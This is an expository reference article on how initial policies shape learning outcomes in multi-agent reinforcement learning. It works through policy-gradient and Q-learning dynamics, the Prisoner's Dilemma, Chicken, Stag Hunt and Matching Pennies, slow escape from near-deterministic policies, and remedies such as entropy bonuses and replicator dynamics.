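# How starting policies shape outcomes in multi-agent reinforcement learning

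## Learning agents, repeated games and what a starting policy is

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to favour actions that bring good results. Because each agent's reward depends on what the others do, much of the research uses very small games, in which two players repeatedly choose between two actions and an experimenter can count every outcome.

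Suppose an experimenter trains two agents on such a game, where each player can cooperate or defect, and the agents cooperate in 97 per cent of rounds both before their first update and after training. If the experimenter measures only the final rate, they might report that the learning algorithm produces cooperation. Even with both rates, they can't tell whether training did nothing or replaced indiscriminate cooperation with a conditional policy that punishes defection, which would be a real achievement.

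Before its first update, an agent has a probability for each action in every situation it can meet. These probabilities are its starting policy, or initialisation. Understanding how a starting policy can determine the result of an experiment requires some vocabulary, two learning rules and four games.

### Policies, returns and two ways to learn

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, or state; the usual notation is $\pi(a\mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The reward is the number an agent receives after each round. Agents try to maximise the return, which is the sum of all rewards with later ones discounted:

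$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures patience. A reward of 3 in every round forever is worth 30 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 6 at $\gamma = 0.5$.

In a repeated game, the state is usually what the agent remembers of earlier rounds. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) let each agent remember one round. In a game of cooperating and defecting, an agent's whole policy then consists of five probabilities: the chance of cooperating in the opening round, and the chance of cooperating after each of the four joint outcomes (the pairs of actions two players can choose in one round).

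Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities directly. The agent holds a number $z_{s,a}$, called a logit, for every action in every state, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{z_{s,a}}}{\sum_b e^{z_{s,b}}}$$

With two actions only the gap between the logits matters. A gap of 0 gives 50/50, a gap of 1 gives about 73/27, and a gap of 4.6 gives 99/1, which is already a near-deterministic policy. In larger problems a neural network computes the logits, and its weights are the parameters $\theta$ that learning changes. After playing an episode (a fixed run of rounds), the agent updates them by

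$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \delta \sum_t \gamma^t \,\bigl(R_t - b(s_t)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Here $\delta$ is the step size, $R_t$ is the discounted return from round $t$ onwards, and $b(s_t)$ is a baseline, typically an estimate of the agent's usual return from that state. The gradient at the end of the formula is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more likely. The update therefore makes an action more likely if it led to a better return than usual, and less likely if it led to a worse one. The sum has no terms for actions the agent never tried.

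Q-learning takes a different route. The agent keeps a Q-table, which holds an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run value of each action in each state. When it takes action $a$ in state $s$, earns $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, it changes one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves towards its target. If the entry is 5, the reward is 1, the best entry in the next state is 5 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the target is $1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5.5$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the entry rises to 5.05.

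An agent that always took the action with the highest entry might never discover that its other entries were wrong, so it needs to explore by sometimes taking a different action. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the most common method, $\epsilon$-greedy choice, in which the agent picks the best-looking action with probability $1-\epsilon$ and a random one with probability $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and two actions, the agent picks the favourite 95 per cent of the time, whether the estimates are 9 and 1 or 5.1 and 4.9. A softmax over the same estimates would pick the favourite almost 100 per cent of the time in the first case and 55 per cent in the second.

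Under $\epsilon$-greedy choice with a fixed $\epsilon$, every action keeps a minimum probability of being tried, however much the values in the table differ. A plain policy-gradient learner has no such minimum. It explores only as much as its current policy randomises, so the starting policy determines how much it explores at the beginning of training.

### Naive learners

Both rules come from the theory of a single agent in a fixed environment. An agent that applies them in a game, treating the other players as part of that environment, is a naive learner. Foerster and colleagues make the idea exact. Write $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$ for the first agent's expected return when the two agents have parameters $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$. The naive learner repeats

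$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

and takes no account of the fact that $\theta^2$ will also change, partly in response to what the first agent does. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a monograph that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, locates the error precisely. A learner does face an ordinary single-agent problem as long as the other policies stay frozen. Once they learn too, it does not, and the single-agent guarantees lapse.

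Naive learners are still the standard baseline. Anyone who wants to show that a cleverer method changes the outcome must first show what two naive learners do from the same starting policies.

### Four games

The payoffs below come from *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, for which Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of language models on these games. Opponent shaping means learning to act in ways that steer another agent's learning. Each cell gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

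| Game | Actions | Both choose the first | Row first, column second | Row second, column first | Both choose the second | Equilibria when played once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | cooperate, defect | 3/3 | 0/4 | 4/0 | 1/1 | One: both defect |
| Chicken | swerve, go straight | 2/2 | 1/3 | 3/1 | −5/−5 | Two pure, one mixed |
| Stag Hunt | stag, hare | 4/4 | 0/3 | 3/0 | 1/1 | Two pure, one mixed |
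| Matching Pennies | heads, tails | 1/−1 | −1/1 | −1/1 | 1/−1 | One, mixed |

A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. In learning terms, as Garrido-Merchán puts it, one more step of improvement by any single agent would change nothing. In a pure equilibrium, each player chooses one action with certainty, while a mixed equilibrium requires players to randomise.

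In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns a player 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defecting is therefore better whatever the other does, so both players defect and earn 1 each, although they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

Chicken has two pure equilibria. In each, one player swerves and gets 1 while the other goes straight and gets 3, so each player prefers the equilibrium where the other swerves. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each player swerves with probability 6/7, because the other player then earns the same on average from swerving as from going straight.

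The Stag Hunt has two pure equilibria, one where both players hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. Both players prefer the stag equilibrium, but a player who hunts stag alone gets nothing. If the co-player hunts stag with probability $q$, then stag earns $4q$ on average and hare earns $2q+1$, so stag is the better choice exactly when $q$ is above one half. In the mixed equilibrium, each player hunts stag with probability one half.

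Matching Pennies has no pure equilibrium. The row player wants the coins to match and the column player wants them to differ, so for any fixed pair of actions, one player would gain by switching. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability.

### Why repetition adds equilibria

When the same players meet repeatedly, a policy can depend on past play, so a player can reward or punish the other. Grim trigger, the simplest case, cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever. Against grim trigger in the Prisoner's Dilemma, steady cooperation earns $3/(1-\gamma)$. Defecting earns 4 once and 1 in every later round, or $4 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Cooperation is at least as good whenever $\gamma \ge 1/3$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, cooperating earns 30 and defecting earns 13, so two grim-trigger players are in equilibrium and cooperate in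 every round. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium.

The folk theorem generalises the point. Under mild conditions, if the players are patient enough, some equilibrium yields almost any average payoffs that the game can produce and that give each player more than it could secure against a hostile opponent. Garrido-Merchán concludes that reporting that two agents reached an equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma conveys almost nothing. Readers also need to know which equilibrium the agents reached and why they reached that one.

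Chicken and the Stag Hunt gain equilibria in the same way. In Chicken, the players can take turns going straight and average 2 each, the same as they would earn if both always swerved, so average reward alone is not enough to distinguish the two patterns. Matching Pennies is the exception because one player's gain is the other's loss. The players cannot both gain by cooperating, so equilibrium payoffs stay at zero however long the game lasts.

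Repeated games can have several stable outcomes even when agents have limited memory. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2025) studies Q-learners that remember one round and play against copies of themselves. Three policies can be stable for these learners: always defect, a one-round version of grim trigger, and Pavlov, which cooperates after any round in which both players did the same thing and defects otherwise. With the payoffs above, Pavlov is stable only if $\gamma$ is greater than 1/2 and the agents explore little.

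These results assume a game with no known last round. If both players know which round is last, they defect in it. They then have no future cooperation to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Garcia Segura and colleagues used episodes of 20 rounds, but their naive learners saw only the payoffs and the previous joint outcome. Such an agent can recognise the first round but not the last, so it cannot reserve defection for the end, and conditional cooperation remains possible.

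### What makes up a starting policy

In the simplest experiments, the starting policy is a few logits that the experimenter sets by hand or draws at random. With a neural network, the initial weights determine the starting policy. Those weights depend on the seed, the number that fixes the random draws of one training run.

A Q-learner's starting policy follows from its initial Q-table and its exploration rule. The table also contains information that the policy does not. Two tables can rank the actions identically, and so give the same starting policy, even if one contains much larger values. The agents will behave alike at first but may then learn quite different things, so optimistic starts, in which the initial values are set above what the actions will earn, need separate treatment. Bertrand and colleagues note that the user can choose the entries of a table, but deep Q-learning replaces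 the table with a network, whose random weights produce initial values that are hard to set deliberately.

A pretrained language model has tendencies from its earlier training, and the prompt affects which of them appear. Its starting policy therefore depends on the weights, the wording of the prompt and the action labels (the words or letters that stand for the actions). Garcia Segura and colleagues measured this in gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, using a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs but different labels. The model cooperated in the first round with probability 0.12 when I and X stood for cooperate and defect, and with probability 0.60 when H and K did.

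Those figures are for the opening round only. The experimenters chose the labels I and X to approximate a cooperation probability of 0.25. The agent with these labels cooperated with probability 0.21 after mutual cooperation, 0.24 after mutual defection, and 0.75 after one of the two outcomes in which the players had acted differently. The 0.25 figure is therefore a fair rough average but a poor description of how the agent would respond to its partner.

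The co-player's starting policy matters too, because a naive learner improves against whatever policy it currently faces. In a single round of the Stag Hunt, a learner does better with stag if its partner starts by playing stag with probability 0.6, but better with hare if that probability is 0.4, because the threshold lies between the two. The learner's own start is the same in both cases. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, therefore treat the parameters of all agents as one joint starting point. They note that the known convergence guarantees for policy gradients cover only starts close to a stable equilibrium, inside what one may call its basin of attraction. For any other start, the guarantees do not establish which equilibrium learning will reach.

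A starting policy is different from the start state of the game. The starting policy occurs once, before the first update, whereas a start state can recur at the beginning of every episode, including episodes played after training has ended. Shcherbinin and colleagues give the two separate symbols. Bertrand and colleagues make them separate conditions in a theorem, which requires that the agents begin with the policy of always defecting and that the game begin as if both had just defected.

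Players with the same starting policies can reach different outcomes if the game begins in a different state. Suppose two players both follow tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last action. If the game begins as though both had just cooperated, they cooperate forever. If it begins as though both had just defected, they defect forever. If it begins as though one had cooperated and the other had defected, each player alternates between cooperating and defecting.

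### Two ways to be misled

A false negative occurs when agents that could learn a strategy show no change because of their starting policy. When Garcia Segura and colleagues reversed the order in which the prompt listed the actions, both agents chose the first action in about 99 per cent of opening rounds. In some seeds, their policies did not change until the experimenters added a reward for randomness.

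A false positive occurs when an outcome that comes from the starting policy looks like a learned strategy. In the same group's experiments on Chicken, a player with extra information about past rounds got its preferred equilibrium in 80 per cent of runs, but in none after the experimenters changed the opponent's action labels.

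## Why a near-deterministic policy hardly learns

An agent that picks one action 99 per cent of the time seldom tries the alternative, so it collects little evidence about it. The softmax function also shrinks every update when a probability is close to 0 or 1, so even an agent that knew all the payoffs exactly would change its policy slowly.

### The slowdown with two actions

Take a single choice between two actions, where the better one pays $D$ more than the other and the agent picks it with probability $p$. The gap between the two logits, $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, describes the whole policy. The expected payoff is the worse action's payoff plus $pD$. A policy-gradient learner moves $z$ in proportion to the slope of that expected payoff:

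$$\frac{dz}{dt} = D\,\frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p)\,D$$

Time $t$ is the number of updates multiplied by the step size. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0099 at $p = 0.01$, so the logit moves about 25 times more slowly when the policy starts at $p = 0.01$. The factor is also 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$. An agent with a tiny gradient is therefore nearly certain, but it may be certain of the wrong action.

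Because $p(1-p) = 1/(2 + e^{z} + e^{-z})$, the equation can be integrated directly. Write $k = \ln\frac{1-p}{p}$ for the starting policy and hold $D$ constant. The time for the better action to rise from $p$ to one half is

$$T = \frac{e^{k} - e^{-k} + 2k}{D}$$

| Starting probability of the better action | Time to reach one half | Updates, if $D = 1$ and the step size is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.9/D | about 49 |
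| 0.10 | 13.3/D | about 133 |
| 0.01 | 108/D | about 1,080 |
| 0.001 | 1,013/D | about 10,130 |

The formula, the table and the other uncited worked figures below are this reference's own calculations. They assume exact gradients and a single trainable logit. If each action has its own logit, the gap between the logits changes twice as fast, so the times in the table halve. In both cases, the time needed to leave the starting policy is roughly proportional to $1/p$ for small $p$, so making $p$ ten times smaller makes that time about ten times longer.

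In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the gap in favour of defecting is always $D = 1$. A naive learner that starts by cooperating with probability 0.99 defects about 2 per cent of the time after 500 updates with a step size of 0.1. An experimenter who stopped there would probably report stable cooperation, although every update pushed towards defection.

### Batches without evidence

Real agents estimate the gradient from the rounds they play. Suppose that in 99 per cent of rounds two players both choose their favourite action, and that they deviate independently and equally often. Each then deviates in about 0.5 per cent of rounds. In a batch of 100 rounds, a given player never deviates with probability $0.99^{50}$, or about 61 per cent, and so can't learn from that batch what reward the alternative would have brought. If the alternative is rewarded only when both players choose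 it, they will rarely see that reward, because both deviate in the same round only about once in 40,000 rounds.

At $p = 0.01$, sampling the rare action gives a gradient term 99 times as large as sampling the common one. Averaged over many batches, these terms produce the slow drift calculated above, but in a single run the policy barely moves for long stretches and makes an occasional much larger move. Two runs with the same starting policy but different seeds can therefore have quite different policies after the same amount of training.

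*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves a more general version for language models. The expected gradient for an input is close to zero whenever the reward has a small standard deviation under the model's own outputs, even if the model is far from the best reward. In the two-action problem that standard deviation is $D\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so it shrinks as the policy approaches certainty. The result also covers Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales the gradient of a whole batch, but inputs with little reward variation still contribute almost nothing compared with the others. An agent in a repeated game may therefore keep learning only in the situations where it still randomises.

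Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO, samples several responses to one prompt and scores each against the group's average. If all of them earn the same reward, every score is zero and the group produces no gradient. *DAPO* (2025), a training system for language models from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards such groups and keeps sampling until it has filled the batch with groups whose rewards differ. Adding this step raised its score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50 per cent. The step only helps if sampling eventually produces a different outcome, which takes many samples when the policy chooses one action with probability 0.999.

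### How a third action deepens the trap

With more than two actions, each logit moves at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage, which is its payoff minus the policy's current average payoff:

$$\frac{dz_a}{dt} = \pi(a)\,\bigl[r(a) - \bar r\,\bigr]$$

With two actions, the better one always gains probability, however slowly, but with three it can lose probability to an inferior action. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with payoffs of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, exact gradients and a step size of 0.4. From starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. With the first two probabilities swapped, it needed more than 7,000 updates to move away from a wrong action.

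The rule above explains the difference. At the bad start the average payoff is 0.149, so the best action's logit rises at a rate of $0.01 \times 0.851 = 0.0085$ and the second-best action's at $0.05 \times 0.751 = 0.0376$. As the worst action's probability falls, most of it goes to the second-best action, which started with five times the best action's probability.

The policy is then near a corner, where one action has almost all the probability. Here that is the second-best action. The worst action still has some probability, which lowers the average payoff and makes the dominant action look better than average. Near the corner, the dominant action's logit grows at about $0.8\,\pi(3) - 0.1\,\pi(1)$, where actions 1 and 3 are the best and the worst, while the best action's logit grows at about $0.1\,\pi(1)$. The best action gains on the dominant one only once it is at least four times as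 likely as the worst. In a five-action example, Mei and colleagues' learner stayed near a corner that favored a suboptimal action for about 8 million updates.

The same work proves that this learner always reaches the best action eventually. The shortfall in payoff after $t$ updates shrinks in proportion to $1/(c^2 t)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in training. With a uniform start over $K$ actions, $c$ is at least $1/K$. If $c$ is 0.001, the factor $1/c^2$ is a million, so the learner can appear to learn nothing during an experiment even though it is guaranteed to converge.

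A uniform start isn't a complete protection either. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed a chain of states with at most three actions in each. The learner begins with a uniform policy, visits all states as starting points and has exact gradients. It still needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\delta}\,|S|^{\,2^{\,c/(1-\gamma)}}$$

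updates to come within an average of 0.07 of the best return, where $\delta$ is the step size, $|S|$ the number of states and $c$ a positive constant. The cause is a delay that compounds along the chain: each key state takes at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time needed by the key state two places before it. This is a worst case that the researchers built on purpose, and it says little about a typical two-player game. It does show that a long delay can arise during training from a perfectly even start, so slow learning alone does not prove that the starting policy was at fault.

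Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, propose a way to weaken the trap. They multiply each action's term in the gradient by a weight between 0 and 1:

$$w(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-A(a)\,\ell(a)/\eta}}, \qquad \ell(a) = -\ln \pi(a)$$

Here $A(a)$ is the advantage, $\ell(a)$ measures how surprising the action is, and $\eta$ is a temperature. A rare action gets a weight near 1 if it does well and near 0 if it does badly, so the bad actions stop reinforcing the dominant one. From the same starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, the gated learner went almost directly to the best action, while the plain learner again needed over 7,000 updates.

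Mei and Osband also tested neural networks. They first trained an image classifier to give the same wrong digit for every picture, for anything from 1 to 10,000 steps, and then let it learn from rewards for 10,000 more. The plain learner's final error rose steadily with the number of steps spent on the wrong digit, while the gated learner's error stayed flat.

For the games in this reference, the benefit is smaller than those results suggest. A two-action game has no third action to filter out, and the gated update leaves the factor $p(1-p)$ in place. Mei and Osband prove, in the limit of zero temperature, a bound on the escape time that grows only with the logarithm of the initial probability ratio. But the bound is also divided by the initial probability of not choosing the dominant action, which is 0.01 for a policy that starts at 99 per cent.

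They also give a counterexample in which the gate does harm. An agent lands in one of two states with equal chance and must use the same probability $p$ of a risky action in both. The risky action gives a reward of 10 in one state and −100 in the other, and the safe action gives 0. Plain policy gradient finds the best choice, $p = 0$. In the zero-temperature limit, the gate discards the −100 reward because its advantage is negative, and learning stops at $p = 1/11$, where the average reward is about −4 per episode. A language model also shares its weights across situations, so the tabular guarantees do not carry over to it.

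### When the other player is learning too

So far we have treated the payoff gap $D$ as constant. In a game, $D$ depends on the other player's policy, so a second learner can change it while the first is stuck.

*Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a game with fully shared interests. The team earns 2 if both agents choose $a$, 1 if both choose $b$, and 0 if they differ. If the partner chooses $a$ with probability $q$, the payoff gap in favour of $a$ is $2q - (1-q) = 3q - 1$. When both agents start with a 0.01 probability of choosing $a$, the gap is −0.97, so each update makes them more likely to choose $b$, the worse outcome. More training can make up for a small gradient, but here it would only make the agents more certain of $b$ because the gradient points the wrong way.

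The two problems can also occur one after the other. In the Stag Hunt, the expected payoff from stag exceeds that from hare by a gap of $2q - 1$ when the partner hunts stag with probability $q$. Say one player starts with a 0.01 probability of hunting stag and the other with 0.6. The first player's gap is 0.2, and if the gap stayed there, that player would need about 540 units of time to reach a probability of one half. The second player's gap is −0.98 because its partner almost always hunts hare, so its probability of hunting stag drops below one half in about 1.7 units. By then the first player's policy has hardly changed, and switching to stag would no longer increase its expected payoff.

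The flexible player adapts to the rigid one, which in Chicken can favour the rigid player. If an agent starts out almost always going straight, a learning opponent's best response is to swerve. Once the opponent does so, the rigid agent earns 3 and the opponent earns 1. The rigid agent may have learned nothing, even though the result looks like learned exploitation.

Agents can also become near-deterministic early in training and then fail to respond to a change. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, trained one player of Matching Pennies against an opponent that shows heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest. They measured regret, which is how much more the best fixed action would have earned than the learner did. With two actions, the regret of softmax policy gradient grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds.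 When they added a third action that always loses, regret grew in direct proportion to the number of rounds. Hedge, an older algorithm that adds up each action's payoffs and applies a softmax to the totals, had nearly constant regret in both versions.

When the opponent switches, the learner almost always plays heads, which was the correct choice until then. The logit for tails rises slowly because tails has a low probability. The logit for heads also falls slowly, because the learner now loses nearly every round and a loss from heads is therefore close to the average result.

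### What holds a policy near its start

PPO and GRPO deliberately limit how far the policy moves on each batch of experience. They reuse a batch for several updates, and to keep the policy close to the one that produced the batch, they clip the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. With the common setting of 0.2, the objective stops rewarding an increase once the ratio passes 1.2. *DAPO* points out that this restricts unlikely actions much more than likely ones. An action with probability 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 before the system collects new data, while an action at 0.9 is unrestricted because its limit of 1.08 is above the maximum probability of 1.

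This limits how fast the policy can change, but the limit is fairly mild. An action whose probability grew by a factor of 1.2 with each round of data collection would go from 0.01 to one half in 22 rounds. When a policy starts out choosing one action 99 per cent of the time, the shortage of samples of the other action and the factor $p(1-p)$ usually slow learning more.

Clipping also changes a policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness given by $-\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$. For two actions, entropy is 0.69 at 50/50 and 0.06 at 99/1. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under conditions typical of pretrained language models, clipping the increases in an action's probability lowers entropy and clipping the decreases raises it. This happens even when the rewards are random and there is nothing to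 learn. In the paper's experiments, training on random rewards made models from several families more deterministic, so a policy can grow more certain during training without learning anything about the payoffs.

Park and colleagues stress that the direction of the effect depends on the starting distribution, in which a few outputs hold most of the probability. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), raising the upper clipping limit also prevented the loss of entropy, and the default setting left less entropy than no clipping. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 0.28 and keeps the lower one at 0.2. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) widens the upper limit only for improbable outputs and narrows it for probable ones. All of this evidence comes from training language models on reasoning tasks, where no second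 learner changes the rewards.

The other common restraint is a penalty for leaving the pretrained model. GRPO subtracts $\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the objective, where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from a frozen reference model, usually the starting model itself. For two actions with a constant payoff gap, the best policy under this penalty satisfies

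$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \frac{D}{\beta}$$

where $p_0$ is the starting probability. With $p_0 = 0.01$, $D = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the better action ends at about 7 per cent however long training lasts. From an even start it would end at 88 per cent. The small gradient only delays learning, whereas this penalty writes the starting policy into the goal. The better action passes one half only if $\beta$ is below about $0.22D$. *DAPO* leaves the penalty out, on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it began.

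### What loosens it, and what each remedy changes

The usual remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds $\tau$ times the entropy to the reward. In the two-action problem, the logit then moves at

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p)\left[D - \tau \ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

The bonus does not remove the factor $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.01$ and $\tau = 0.2$, it adds 0.92 to the payoff gap, which nearly doubles the initial speed if the gap is 1 and multiplies it by about 19 if the gap is 0.05. Mei and colleagues used $\tau = 0.2$ in their five-action example and found much faster convergence than the 8 million updates needed without the bonus.

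The bonus changes the learner's target. Mei and colleagues show that the best policy under the bonus is a softmax of the payoffs divided by $\tau$. With a gap of 0.05, the agent ends up choosing the better action only 56 per cent of the time. The bonus can also make a worse action more likely, raising the probability of one that pays 0.5 less than the favourite from 1 per cent to about 8. When a frozen policy starts to move after a bonus is added, as Garcia Segura and colleagues saw with their language models, the movement alone does not show that the agents have responded to the game. Mei and colleagues suggest switching the bonus off after a first phase, but their bound on the length of that phase grows with $e^{1/\tau}$, so a weak bonus may have to run for a long time.

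With two learners, a strong enough entropy bonus can remove a bad outcome. Zhang and colleagues prove that their learners reach the global optimum when the entropy bonus outweighs the curvature of the reward, provided that every action keeps a minimum probability. However, this optimum maximizes the reward and the bonus combined. In their 2/1/0 game, a bonus of weight 1 leaves a single best policy, in which each agent chooses $a$ about 80 per cent of the time. The team then earns 1.33 on average, compared with 2 for perfect coordination and 1 for the bad outcome.

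An experimenter can also force exploration with random actions, as in $\epsilon$-greedy choice. The batches then contain the alternative action, but a softmax learner still moves its logit at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)$, so forced exploration solves only the sampling problem. (Q-learners can also get stuck despite exploring, because of the values in their tables.) In a repeated game, the random actions also affect the other player. If two grim-trigger players each act at random in 10 per cent of rounds, one of them defects by accident after about ten rounds on average, and cooperation ends permanently.

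Other remedies remove the factor $p(1-p)$ itself. Natural policy gradient cancels it by measuring the size of a step by how much the policy changes instead of the parameters. Neural replicator dynamics, which Hennes and colleagues introduced, gets the same effect by changing one line of the usual update, so that it moves each logit by the action's advantage without first multiplying that advantage by the action's probability. In the two-action problem the logit gap then closes at the constant rate $D$, and the time to reach one half is $k/D$. From $p = 0.01$ that is $4.6/D$ instead of $108/D$, and from $p = 0.001$ it is $6.9/D$ instead of $1{,}013/D$. In tests by Hennes and colleagues on Rock-Paper-Scissors and three small card games, including versions in which the payoffs changed during training, the method came closer to equilibrium than softmax policy gradient.

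These gains depend on knowing what the rare action would have earned. An agent that estimates payoffs from its own sampled actions must divide by the probability of the action it took, to correct for how rarely it samples that action. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) points out that this division cancels against the factor $\pi(a)$ in the ordinary update. The replicator update lacks that factor, so a single sample of an action with probability 0.01 gets a weight of 100. This makes the update noisier, and Morrill and colleagues propose a capped version that lies between the two methods. The logits can also grow without limit, so Hennes and colleagues stop updating them beyond a threshold.

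A third approach replaces the softmax. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) describes the escort transform, which makes each action's probability proportional to a power of the absolute value of its parameter. An agent that uses this transform provably moves away from a near-deterministic policy quickly. The transform suits agents built from scratch better than pretrained language models, which already produce their probabilities with a softmax.

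Even replicator learners can be slow to leave a position they have held for a long time. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) ran Hedge and replicator dynamics on Rock-Paper-Scissors and changed the payoffs every 3,000 iterations. Both slowed sharply after a change, because the values they had accumulated still reflected the old equilibrium. In the two-action formula, a learner that has built up a logit gap of $k$ must first close that gap at rate $D$, and a long period of steady success makes $k$ large.

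## Which equilibrium the agents reach

Starting policies can delay the outcome by slowing learning. When a game has several equilibria, they can also determine which one the agents reach, however long they train. The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting policies from which a given learning rule leads to it. In a game with two players and two actions each, a player's policy is a single probability, so each pair of starting policies is a point in a square, and one can draw the basins and the border between them.

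### Two games with two basins

In the Stag Hunt, let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities with which the two players hunt stag. Stag beats hare for the first player by $2y-1$ and for the second by $2x-1$. Two naive learners therefore change their logit gaps in favour of stag at the rates

$$\frac{dz_x}{dt} = x(1-x)(2y-1), \qquad \frac{dz_y}{dt} = y(1-y)(2x-1)$$

If both players start above one half, both probabilities rise to 1, and if both start below, both fall to 0. From a mixed start, such as 0.3 against 0.8, the first player moves towards stag and the second towards hare, and the outcome depends on which player's probability crosses one half first.

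Which equilibrium the agents reach depends on where they start relative to the line $x+y=1$. On the line, their probabilities of hunting stag are equally far from one half on opposite sides, so they move at equal speeds in opposite directions and meet at the mixed equilibrium. Paths of these equations cannot cross, so every start above the line ends with both hunting stag and every start below it ends with both hunting hare. The start of 0.3 and 0.8 is above the line, so it leads to stag. Replicator dynamics, a standard model from evolutionary game theory, drops the factors $x(1-x)$ and $y(1-y)$, which changes the speeds but does not move the line.

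A rigid player may not prevail against a more rigid one. In the earlier example, the player starting at 0.01 prevailed over one starting at 0.6. If the second player starts at 0.995 instead, the pair ends at stag, because the second player is even slower to abandon stag than the first is to abandon hare.

In Chicken, let $x$ and $y$ be the first and second players' probabilities of swerving. The first player's expected payoff from swerving minus that from going straight is $6-7y$, so swerving is better when $y<6/7$. The line $x=y$ now separates the starting policies that lead to different pure equilibria. Players who start with the same probability stay identical and move to the mixed equilibrium, but if one starts even slightly less likely to swerve, that player ends up going straight and the other swerving.

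Suppose player A starts by swerving with probability 0.4 and player B with probability 0.6. With exact gradients and a step size of 0.1, they move roughly as follows:

| Updates | A swerves | B swerves | A's gain from swerving instead of going straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.8 |
| 30 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.96 | −0.7 |
| 160 | 0.17 | 0.98 | −0.9 |

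At first both players learn to swerve more, because crashes are heavily penalized. B has the stronger incentive to swerve because A is more likely to go straight, and B's probability of swerving reaches 6/7 while A's is still near one half. From then on, A does better by going straight. A finishes with a payoff of 3 per round and B with 1. Both used the same algorithm, step size and information, so A's higher payoff does not mean that it is the better strategist.

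This also happens with much smaller differences. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, drew the starting parameters of two naive learners from a narrow distribution around zero, so both began close to 50/50. In every run of Chicken, one learned to go straight and the other to swerve, and small differences in the starting parameters determined which was which. The language-model result in Chicken that disappeared when the experimenters changed the opponent's action labels may have a similar explanation.

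### One basin, or none

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, agents reach mutual defection from any starting policies that give defection some probability, which affect only how long that takes.

In Matching Pennies, each player's best response keeps changing as the other learns, so naive learners circle the mixed equilibrium instead of settling on it. Their starting policies determine how wide the circle is at first, and finite steps make it wider. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) shows this for a simplified zero-sum game, where each naive step of size $\alpha$ multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by $1+\alpha^2$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the distance doubles in about 140 steps.

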